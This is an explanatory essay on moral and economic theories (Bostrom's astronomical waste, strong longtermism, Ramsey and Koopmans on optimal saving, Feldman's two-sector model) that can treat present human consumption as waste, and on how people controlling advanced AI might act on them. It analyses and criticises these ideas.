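# Maximizing and expansionist ideologies that count present human consumption as waste

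## What does it mean to treat consumption as waste, and why does it matter who controls AI?

Several moral theories and political programmes treat what living people consume as a loss, because the same resources could have gone into growth, space settlement, future lives or national power. Governments have at times acted on such ideas. Advanced AI gives them new importance because it could give a few people control of most of an economy, and those people would then decide how much of its output everyone else receives.

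Suppose one person controls an economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work. She can use next winter's electricity, steel and machine labour to keep a city of a million people warm and its shops full, or to build more power plants and factories by spring. Heating the homes is consumption, because people use up the resources in living their lives, as they do with food, medicine and leisure. Building the plants is investment, which gives up something now to produce more later. Either choice has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she passes over. The opportunity cost of supplying the city is the plants and factories and everything they would have produced.

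Everything has an opportunity cost, so having one does not make heating wasteful. To call it waste, an AI controller must rank the alternative higher, even after counting the comfort of a million people. An AI controller is any person, company or government that commands advanced AI and the wealth it produces, with few others able to overrule it. How a controller ranks heating against the alternative depends on what it wants and on how much of that is enough.

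### How much is enough

A modest amount of resources nearly satisfies a satiable preference. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from *r* units of wealth is *r*/(*r* + 1), where 1 is complete satisfaction. With 1,000 units, her satisfaction is 0.999, and giving half of them away lowers it only to 0.998. If her preference were linear, she would value each additional unit as much as the last, so giving half away would halve her satisfaction. A maximizer wants as much as possible of one thing, whether happy lives, territory or output, and sees no amount of it as enough.

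Total utilitarianism, a respectable moral theory, leads to linear preferences. It holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so a new happy life is a gain even if it benefits nobody already alive, and the billionth such life adds as much as the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied this theory to space settlement in *Astronomical Waste*. Starlight now goes unused, and an advanced civilization could use its energy to support worthwhile lives. Even on his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. He adds that someone who isn't a strict utilitarian, and who values friendship, character or beauty, would reach the same conclusion as long as she doesn't count a life for less because many others exist or because it comes later.

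Many people do not accept those conditions. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how actions affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and an empty galaxy deprives no such person of a life. Discounting, or counting later benefits for less, also weakens the case. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, and one a thousand years away for less than a trillionth. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives some discounting, but it is not a call for people to live on less. He cares far more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because a catastrophe would lose billions of years and a delay only a few.

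### The argument that sharing is cheap

The usual reason for not worrying about the city is that heating it would cost the controller so little. People value each extra unit of wealth less than the last. A controller millions of times richer than anyone today would already have every comfort, so she would give up almost nothing by keeping everyone else warm and fed, and even slight goodwill should be enough to make her do it.

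Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, gives a careful version of this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). On the paper's account, most people have self-interested wants, which they satisfy quickly, and altruistic wants, which they satisfy slowly or never. While they are poor, they spend on themselves. As they grow richer, extra spending improves their own lives less and less, until even a weak wish to do good leads them to spend nearly everything they have left over on it.

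The same reasoning works for any want that is slow to satiate, whether or not it is kind. Forethought points out that someone could prefer 2,000 blissful copies of herself exactly twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as others collect coins, or want ever more shrines to her own image. Even ordinary self-interest may stop being satiable. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but he thought future technology could turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and saw no clear reason why the returns to those must diminish. Today's rich offer little reassurance either. Forethought puts billionaires' wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and their giving at about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. It rightly treats the comparison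 as weak evidence, because much of this wealth is stock in companies that the owners want to keep controlling, and because a person with a large purpose might spend on things other than charity.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a small model to show how spending on basics can depend on who holds the wealth. Each person's utility is √*x* + 0.025*y*, plus a minute term for goods that everyone values. Here *x* is her spending on her own basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, and *y* is her spending on a private project that she values linearly, such as simulations of herself. She buys basics until another dollar on them adds no more utility than a dollar on the project, which happens when 1/(2√*x*) falls to 0.025, at *x* = 400. If she owned an entire $100 trillion economy, she would still spend only $400 on basics and put the rest into the project. If the same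 wealth were divided evenly among ten billion people with her tastes, each would spend $400 on basics, for a total of $4 trillion. The dollar figures are only illustrative, and Forethought is very uncertain about people's long-run preferences. But tastes are identical in both cases, so the ten-billion-fold difference in spending on basics comes entirely from how the wealth is distributed.

In the example, providing everyone's basics would cost $4 trillion, which is only 4 per cent of the controller's wealth. But spending it would leave her with 4 per cent less of her project, so she needs some reason to pay. An optimist could fairly object that hardly anyone cares nothing for other people's basics, as she does. Suppose instead that she cares about each other person's basics a tenth as much as about her own. Under the tastes assumed here, she would then spend $4 on each of them, which buys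 a hundredth of the food she would provide if she cared about them as much as herself. Making her richer would not raise that amount, because every additional dollar would go to the project.

People might still bargain for their share, since the needs of those alive now can mostly be satisfied with few resources. Forethought describes a possible settlement in which a majority with common-sense values keeps the Milky Way for a pleasant, ordinary utopia and a minority of total utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups with different linear goals would find it harder to agree, because each could use every galaxy the other wanted. But a bargain requires both sides to have something to offer or withhold.

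### What rulers have needed people for

So far, the powerful have usually had self-interested reasons to keep people fed. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after people. People bring in money through taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. In another chapter, Drago and Laine write that leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people".

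Oil states partly show what happens when a government's money doesn't come from its people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a head. Each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so a credible threat of revolt pushes them to provide welfare, and without one they can keep the money. Norway spent its oil money well for a different reason. It had a stable democracy and a competent, fairly honest bureaucracy before it found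 oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

Automation would weaken both rulers' financial dependence on their citizens and their fear of revolt. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak; a leader with an AI workforce could take on something as large without having to persuade anyone that it was a good idea. If machines do the work and the fighting, citizens can no longer put pressure on a government by striking, and an uprising has little chance of success. Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, does not run out, so a government funded by it has little reason to develop its citizens' skills in case that income ends. Many people would then depend on transfers. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with few savings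 when AI takes over their work could be unable to support themselves, even in an economy of immense output.

None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours allows that AI may prove less capable than its makers expect, and that voters, regulators and the press, who stand to lose from concentrated power, may manage to spread the gains. It also argues that autocrats repress people largely to protect their own position, so a ruler whose position was perfectly safe would have less reason to jail or torture anyone. Such a ruler would also lose the practical reason to help people, and production would follow whatever the ruler wanted. Drago and Laine suggest colonies on Mars or control over territory as possible aims, and expect that much of such an economy could run in loops without human customers.

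### Goals that can make consumption look like waste

The relevant goals fall into three groups. The most philosophical group aims to maximize total value, and Bostrom's argument about space colonization is the best example. People who hold this goal care about wellbeing, including that of people alive now. Their goal conflicts with the interests of living people because far more people could exist later.

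Expansion into space can also be a goal in its own right, whether or not it makes anyone happier. The Space Settlement Institute, which campaigns for property rights in space, reports in *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* that Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that SpaceX would prioritize a city on the Moon, with a self-sustaining settlement within a decade. The plan does not call for anyone on Earth to consume less. It would become a maximizing goal only for someone who valued each new settlement as much as the last and saw ordinary spending as taking resources from the fleet.

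In national-greatness ideologies, the state or the people as a whole plays the role that future lives play for the utilitarian. *Dominion*, an opinion piece in the American online magazine Pirate Wires, laments that since the Moon landing the United States "has not grown, in either a literal or spiritual sense", and blames treaties that ended territorial claims in Antarctica and in space. Someone can hold this view and still want generous pensions. But a national-greatness project in the strict sense puts industrial, military or monumental aims ahead of citizens' living standards.

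A controller could also leave the same city unheated for other motives. A greedy controller keeps resources for her own enjoyment, as the ruling circle in Equatorial Guinea did, and so far as that enjoyment can be satiated, enough wealth should cure her greed. A cruel controller wants people to suffer and would use resources to make them suffer, whereas a maximizer gains nothing from suffering and prefers to use the resources elsewhere. A paternalist withholds things for the recipient's supposed good, so he may limit drink or gambling but has no reason to object to heating. A person who wants machines to replace humanity objects to people existing at all, however little they consume. Real people mix these motives, and the collector of galaxies from Forethought's examples is both greedy and a maximizer. The distinction still matters because a controller who believes she is withholding food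 for something greater than herself can do so with a clear conscience and can ask others to help.

### A test for the motive

For a goal of this kind to lead a controller to withhold what people need, four things must all be true:

1. She holds the goal, and wants it for its own sake.
2. She holds it as linear and overriding, so that no amount is enough and no other concern outweighs it.
3. She sees people's consumption as a real cost to it.
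4. She is free to act.

Holding the goal is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet, and it proves little by itself, as the lunar city suggests. Putting the goal above everything else is much harder, because someone who also cares a good deal about the people around her will feed them before returning to the project.

Whether consumption sets back a maximizer's goal depends on circumstances as much as on values. While a project needs workers or soldiers, feeding them helps it succeed, so a maximizer has good reason to do it. A total utilitarian also values a warm home for the wellbeing it provides, so she would put resources into a power plant instead of heating only if she believed the plant would eventually produce more wellbeing. Automation removes the first reason to provide for people, because the project no longer needs them, but a total utilitarian would still value their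 wellbeing.

How far the people who control AI could act on the view that consumption is waste depends on voters, courts, rivals, employees and other governments. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an extreme case, dismantling the Sun. One reader replied that most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, so any system that gave them even a modest say would probably leave the Sun where it is. The reader thought the project would most likely need something like a fanatical dictatorship.

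## How does the astronomical-waste argument work, and what does it tell people to do?

The first half of Bostrom's paper makes colonizing space quickly look like the most valuable thing anyone could do, but the second half advises most utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that a civilization could build a planet-sized computer beside each star and run simulated people on it, if conscious digital minds are possible. Each computer might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Together the computers would perform 10⁵⁵ operations per second, enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at once. If each person lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains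 about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He then repeats the sum for people of flesh and blood, supposing that an average star could support ten billion of them.

| | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

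The star count comes from ordinary astronomy, though it is heavily rounded. The other inputs are much less certain. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build things atom by atom. Estimates of the brain's processing power are rough, and nobody knows whether a computer that matched it would be conscious. The figure of ten billion people per star, about the Earth's current population, is an assumption.

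Yet the inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If the digital figure were a trillion trillion times too high, a century's delay would still prevent 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population. Bostrom sets aside a larger published estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it counts energy that no known technology could use.

Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since a civilization able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to, and the assumption is less safe if a few people decide how everyone else lives.

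### Safety before speed

On these numbers, bringing space settlement forward by one second would add more lives than almost any charity could save. Bostrom accepts this but points out that the calculation leaves out the chance that settlement never happens.

Bostrom's comparison of delay and existential risk takes only simple algebra. If a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total, while lowering existential risk by *p* gains the fraction *p*. The two are equal when *d* = *pT*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if *T* is one billion and *p* is one percentage point, or 0.01, the break-even delay is ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million", and a longer-lived universe would raise the figure further.

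Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", because realistic choices might shift space settlement only by years or decades. By the same formula, a total utilitarian should accept at most a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of catastrophe in exchange for settling space a year sooner.

A lasting tyranny could also count as an existential catastrophe, since it might permanently limit humanity's potential. Someone who controlled AI and took Bostrom seriously would therefore have to consider the risk that she or a successor might lock in a poor future.

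### Why person-affecting utilitarians have more reason to hurry

The advice changes for someone with a person-affecting view. She doesn't count the trillions of people who might never be born. For her, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. If nobody alive will live to see space settled, Bostrom estimates that extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living, or 240 billion years of life. He considers this a terrible loss, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. She would have to divide her efforts according to where she could do the most good.

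Some people alive now might live long enough to benefit, however, because medicine might learn to halt ageing or technology might advance very fast within a few decades. Bostrom thinks it unwise to put the chance of such a breakthrough below 1 per cent. A person who reached that future might enjoy billions of years of experience with greatly expanded powers, so even a 1 per cent chance of reaching it could be enormously valuable. People must survive until then to benefit, so time matters much more here than it does to a total utilitarian.

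About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If nearly all the value lies in present people reaching that future, a year's delay for the sake of safety is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of avoiding catastrophe by roughly 0.75 per cent, for instance from 80 per cent to 80.6. If *T* is a billion years, the total utilitarian would accept the same delay for an improvement of one part in a billion. The person-affecting utilitarian needs an improvement several million times as large. Bostrom concludes that she should emphasize speed and balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

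None of this gives her a reason to let people go hungry, because people without food or medicine die sooner, and she is hurrying for their sake. She might reasonably ask people to give up some luxuries to pay for faster medical research.

### The size of the endowment and the rate of loss

The supercluster is a small part of what a civilization from Earth could reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this light can eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least 100 million times as many stars as Bostrom counted. Its contents are an upper limit on the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever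 reach and use.

A civilization whose ships kept up a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that small self-copying probes that coast after launch could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. Their totals are lower than Ord's partly because coasting probes slow down as space expands, and partly because the totals include only bright galaxies.

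"Eternity in Six Hours", by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes taking the planet Mercury apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Six hours of the Sun's output would then provide enough energy to launch two probes to every galaxy within reach at 80 per cent of light speed. This assumes a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. With a 500-ton machine, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short by cosmic standards. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest assumptions. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our own small group of galaxies.

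The boundary of the reachable universe closes in by about one light year every year. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year slip out of reach for good, or about one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1 per cent. On this measure, one percentage point of existential risk matters as much as about 50 million years of delay, five times the figure from the simple formula. Delay becomes serious only on a scale of a billion years, when about a fifth of the galaxies would be out of reach.

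In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects the "grand strategy of haste" that the absolute numbers might seem to support. In his later paper, he adds that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it led to an improvement of even one part in five billion in the speed of the ships, the chance of a successful launch or the quality of what people later built.

The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on astronomical waste uses a different calculation, from a 2013 blog post by the researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so one would not expect it to run down by more than about one part in ten billion a year. A decade's delay would therefore reduce what is attainable by about a billionth. A 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe over the same decade would reduce it by a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

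Bostrom, who describes starlight as going to waste, may also overstate how much a civilization loses by arriving late. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, and Ord suggests that a civilization able to tap that energy could ignore the starlight it had missed.

These estimates assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes some evidence against the model, though current measurements fit it to within about 10 per cent. If the acceleration stopped, galaxies might never become unreachable, and the case for hurrying would be even weaker.

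### Would the galaxies stay empty?

The losses Bostrom calculates occur only if nobody else would use the resources. He concedes in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that another civilization won't have settled much of it first. If another civilization would fill a galaxy with lives as good as ours, an impartial utilitarian would see little loss in humans failing to reach it. Both delay and human extinction would then be smaller losses than his main estimates imply.

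Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations make it less likely than it sounds that other civilizations will settle the universe if we don't. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from some 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody has seen any, which suggests that civilizations able to send them are rare or have hidden themselves. If they are rare, most of the reachable universe will stay empty without us, and Bostrom's estimates are still roughly right.

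Armstrong and Sandberg describe another reason for haste. A civilization that would otherwise leave the universe alone might seize it for fear that a rival would use it against them. Each side can regard its own expansion as defence and the other's as attack. An AI controller who reasoned this way would want speed even if she cared nothing for Bostrom's argument. But rivals who have not appeared in billions of years are unlikely to arrive in the decade she saves by making people live on less.

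### From Bostrom to strong longtermism

Later philosophers tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, Nick Beckstead argued from much less specific assumptions that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. He made the case more simply in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014).

Beckstead starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes people slightly better off for two centuries but much worse off for many centuries afterward. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born later under depletion would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion has harmed none of them. Nearly everyone still thinks the community should conserve.

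Beckstead infers that the quality of future lives matters, regardless of who lives them. He adds a Principle of Scale, on which improving the lives of *N* people is *N* times as good as doing the same for one. If the future holds enormous numbers of people, and if present choices can improve their lives, then improving them outweighs any short-term gain. He calls these last assumptions the most questionable steps. He doesn't prove that the Principle of Scale holds for enormous numbers, but says he sees no compelling reason for it to fail. A commenter replied that the reasons for accepting it in ordinary cases may not carry over to strange ones.

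This version bears more directly on consumption than Bostrom's because it begins with present people consuming less for the sake of later ones, though in Parfit's case they give up only a slight improvement. Beckstead's version also counts against some controllers, because he lists permanent inequality in resources, caused by advanced machine intelligence, among the changes of course that could matter most.

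Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill turned these ideas into a general thesis in their 2019 working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the most important one. They claimed that in a wide class of decisions the best option is among the few with the best effects on the very long run. When evaluating actions, they wrote, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They meant this as a method for finding the best option, on the assumption that near-term effects would rarely change the answer, but it is alarming if read as an instruction to someone with power over other people's food.

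Two years later, in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they revised the thesis to cover only "the most important decision situations", such as how a society spends unrestricted money or how a person chooses a career. The revised thesis is that, in these situations, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and its far-future benefits are much larger than its near-term ones. They still say that one can look for such options by first considering only far-future effects. They add that near-term benefits can be large, and that their claim is only comparative.

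Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. In their smallest scenario, humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10¹⁴ future lives. To match the nets in that scenario, $100 would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 2.5 chances in ten million billion, and a billion dollars by 2.5 chances in a billion. The required reduction is smaller still in larger scenarios, which reach 10⁴⁵ lives if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Even a very improbable scenario can decide the result. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that biological people settle the whole galaxy adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on how one treats such small probabilities.

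### Speed, safety and the final use of resources

If the controller deciding whether to heat a city of a million people were a total utilitarian persuaded by Bostrom, she might cut off the heating to settle space sooner, to pay for protection against catastrophe, or to use the city's energy for other minds.

Bostrom gives some support to the idea that depriving a city could speed up space settlement, since he counts economic productivity among the things that would bring settlement forward. But on Ord's figures, a year gained is worth only about one part in five billion of the future. If the deprivation raised the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than that, through revolt, war or carelessness, it would do more harm than good to the future. The launches themselves don't require anyone to go cold. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilization spread over a few star systems could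 "spend nearly all available energy for our own amusement" and still power them many times over. Austerity could help only at an earlier stage, by building the necessary industry sooner, and the size of that benefit depends on the returns to investment.

This defence of the city is incomplete, because Bostrom shows that safety matters more than speed, but not that present consumption does. Even on his most cautious figure, one second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people now alive. If the controller came to believe that the dangerous period was over, or that cutting the heating added no risk, the argument for haste would again apply in full.

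Bostrom supports spending on safety much more clearly, since he thinks standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on reducing existential risk. He estimates that a supercluster settled by biological humans would hold 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. One chance in a billion billion of saving that future is worth a trillion lives in expectation, which could justify a great deal of hardship if the spending really reduced the risk. Extra spending would probably stop reducing it long before it absorbed an entire economy, because there is only so much useful monitoring or research to fund. Bostrom is also writing for people deciding where to put their own efforts, and he never proposes taking necessities from anyone else.

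Greaves and MacAskill appear to offer the city firmer protection, because their argument concerns far-future benefits that people can secure "without net near-future harm". But in their main examples, they measure harm against a situation in which the resources go to waste. By that standard, a controller who spends her electricity on asteroid defence harms nobody, because the electricity would otherwise have been wasted. If the comparison is with a city that already has heating, switching the heating off is plainly a harm. They expect that other plausible baselines would make little difference to their argument, but the choice of baseline could be fatal for people in the city.

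Bostrom counts unused energy as waste and says nothing about taking energy from people who use it, but his premises lead toward doing so. By his figures, one star could run 10²⁵ digital minds. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, enough for some five million billion minds, or roughly 600,000 for every person alive. Someone who considered those lives as good as ours, and who valued only the total, would regard the living planet as an inefficient use of sunlight even after every danger had passed.

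The physics of computing could strengthen this motive. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation as now. He treats this as an upper bound because hardware may not work in such cold, and other researchers have questioned the approach. A maximizer who believed the estimate would rather store energy than use it, and would count every use of it today as a loss.

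She would still be fighting over a tiny part of the endowment, since the Sun is one star among at least 10²¹. She would also have to be sure that digital minds are conscious, and that enough small gains for them can outweigh the survival of people already alive. Many moral views reject that kind of adding up, and Heikkinen (2022) argues in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that a range of them are incompatible with strong longtermism.

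## How much consumption does growth theory tell a planner to give up?

A controller who cuts a city's heating to build power plants can use those plants to build still more. The economic theory of how far such a trade should go began with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save to maximize total enjoyment over all time.

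### Ramsey's answer

Ramsey gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment and called discounting it "ethically indefensible". He also assumed that wealth can raise enjoyment only up to a ceiling, which he named bliss. A nation should therefore save enough to reach bliss or keep approaching it, and the only question is how fast it should do so.

John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a simple argument for his saving rule. Suppose a nation saves £300 this year. If it saved one pound less, it would need an extra 1/300 of a year to save the same amount, which would delay everything afterwards by 1/300 of a year. Spending the pound therefore loses 1/300 of the gap between present yearly enjoyment and bliss, the highest yearly enjoyment attainable. Under the best plan, this loss equals the enjoyment that the pound buys now, so the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from spending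 one more pound, equals the gap.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family earning £500 a year. On his invented scale, spending £200 a year gives 3 units of enjoyment, and bliss, reached at £5,000, gives 8. The family should spend about £200 and save £300. At that level of spending, an extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the £300 saved times 1/60 equals the 5 units by which the family falls short of bliss. Ramsey admitted that saving 60 per cent of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

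Ramsey's planner wants the largest total of enjoyment, but the ceiling on enjoyment also limits how much wealth she wants. If people reach that ceiling, which Ramsey called bliss, more wealth adds nothing to their enjoyment and they can stop saving. Ramsey also left out distribution by assuming that a nation's total consumption determines how its members share it. His rule therefore can't distinguish a family that saves for its own descendants from a population that goes without while its ruler's wealth grows.

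Ramsey had been less strict about discounting in a private after-dinner talk that predates the paper. He told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that this had almost no present value at compound interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and the proper rate for a society in the paper. Someone who controlled an AI and had nobody to overrule her could easily confuse the two rates.

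### The modern rule

Later economists replaced bliss with three numbers. The return on investment, *r*, is the yearly gain on each dollar invested. The discount rate, *δ*, is how much less wellbeing counts for each year it is delayed. *η* measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, a quarter as much if *η* is 2, and a sixteenth as much if *η* is 4.

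A dollar saved today becomes 1 + *r* dollars next year. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, each of those dollars does about *ηg* less good because people are richer, and the planner discounts it by a further *δ* because it comes later. Under the best plan, shifting a dollar between years gains nothing, so *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, and consumption should grow at (*r* − *δ*)/*η*.

The simplest economy to work this through is one whose output is proportional to its capital, so that twice as many machines make twice as many goods. If people save a share *s* of output, capital grows at *sr*. Consumption must grow at the same rate. If it grew faster, it would eventually use up the capital, and if it grew more slowly, people would be piling up machines they never used for their own benefit. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

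*s* = (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*).

With no discounting, the return *r* cancels out and the saving rate is 1/*η*, or 25 per cent for *η* = 4 and 50 per cent for *η* = 2. A higher return makes each saved dollar more productive, but it also makes later people richer, so they need that dollar less. Here the two effects offset each other.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Partha Dasgupta applied this formula to the values that three economists had chosen in their work on climate change, with a return of 5 per cent a year. The table adds the two cases above and how long it takes for consumption to overtake what it would have been with no saving.

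| Values | *δ* | *η* | Share saved | Growth of consumption a year | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0 | 4 | 25% | 1.25% | 23 |
| No discounting | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 28 |
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% | 33 |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 26 |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% | 80 |

Under Stern's values, people would at first consume 2 per cent of what they produce, and most of them would die before the policy made anyone better off.

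### Why the last step has no best plan

When *δ* is 0 and *η* falls to 1, the formula gives a permanent saving rate of 100 per cent. Under a plan that saves 91 per cent, consumption starts a tenth lower than under one that saves 90 per cent, but it grows slightly faster, overtakes after about 210 years and stays ahead. Its total over endless time is therefore larger. A plan that saves 92 per cent is better still, and the same holds for every further increase short of 100 per cent. But a nation that saves everything never consumes anything, which is the worst outcome of all, so no plan is best.

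Tjalling Koopmans found a similar problem in an economy where each extra machine adds less than the last. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), he considered a population that grows without end and a planner who gives every person equal weight. She can save now so that people can later run down the capital and consume heavily. The longer she waits, the more people will be there to enjoy it, so waiting longer is always better. As Shiell (2005) recounts in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Koopmans later called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". He thought the planner could avoid it by discounting future wellbeing, or by comparing the average person's wellbeing in each period regardless of how many people were alive. He thought that the open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical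 thought".

Shiell proposes a third way, rejecting any plan under which consumption ever falls. A temporary feast would break this rule, so nobody has a reason to save for one. Early generations then build up capital until the economy reaches the highest consumption it can sustain, and later generations promise to consume no more than that. However, his planner may reject a plan that would make everyone better off if some generations would consume more than the sustainable level.

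The paradox undermines a promise that an AI controller might make to the people in the unheated city, that their sacrifice is temporary and she'll release the wealth when it has grown. If her goal has the form Koopmans described, she will find on the promised day that it is better to keep waiting.

### Creating people instead of enriching them

Koopmans took the size of the population as given. A total utilitarian who can choose it has more reason to save, because she can spend extra resources on new lives instead of on making the same people richer.

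Suppose a person who consumes *c* units has wellbeing √*c* − 5, so her life is barely worth living at 25 units. If one person consumes a million units, her wellbeing is 995, and doubling the resources raises it to only about 1,409. But a planner could instead use a million units to support 10,000 people on 100 units each, giving each a wellbeing of 5 and a total of 50,000. With two million units, she could support 20,000 such people, for a total of 100,000. Extra consumption still loses value for each person at the usual rate, but the planner's total doubles whenever her resources double, so her *η* in the formula falls to 0.

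She then has little reason to let anyone consume early. At a return of 5 per cent, resources that could support one life today could support about 131 in a century. She'd keep waiting until growth slowed, perhaps because her civilization had run out of new matter and energy to use. People alive now would lose heavily, since their needs can't wait a century, and on a person-affecting view the 131 later lives would not make up for their loss.

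### Machines that make machines

A saving rate doesn't determine what a planner should build. Grigory Feldman, an economist at the Soviet state planning commission, addressed this question in its journal in 1928, the year of Ramsey's paper. The American economist Evsey Domar brought his model to English readers in 1957. Feldman divided the economy into two sectors, one that makes machines and one that uses machines to make consumer goods. In his model, machines cannot move between sectors once installed, and the planner decides what share of new machines is used to make more machines.

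Suppose an economy makes 90 units of consumer goods and 10 of machines each year, and each unit of yearly output in either sector requires three units of machinery, which Dasgupta gives as a typical estimate for factories, roads and buildings. Under one plan, 20 per cent of new machines go to the machine-making sector, and under the other, 60 per cent. After five years, yearly consumption is 106 units under the first plan and 101 under the second. The second plan catches up in the ninth year, and after twenty years consumption is 202 units under the first and 447 under the second. But if the planner sent every new machine to the machine-making sector, consumption would stay at 90 units for ever while the output of machines grew by more than a third each year.

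Consumption never falls in this example, but at first it rises more slowly than it could. In practice, Soviet planners restricted consumption much more. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed a very similar model in the early 1950s, and it shaped India's Second Five-Year Plan, which started in 1956 and favoured heavy industry. Both models assume that the country can't buy its machines abroad. Critics of the Indian plan argued that a country able to export cloth and import machinery had less need to build steelworks first.

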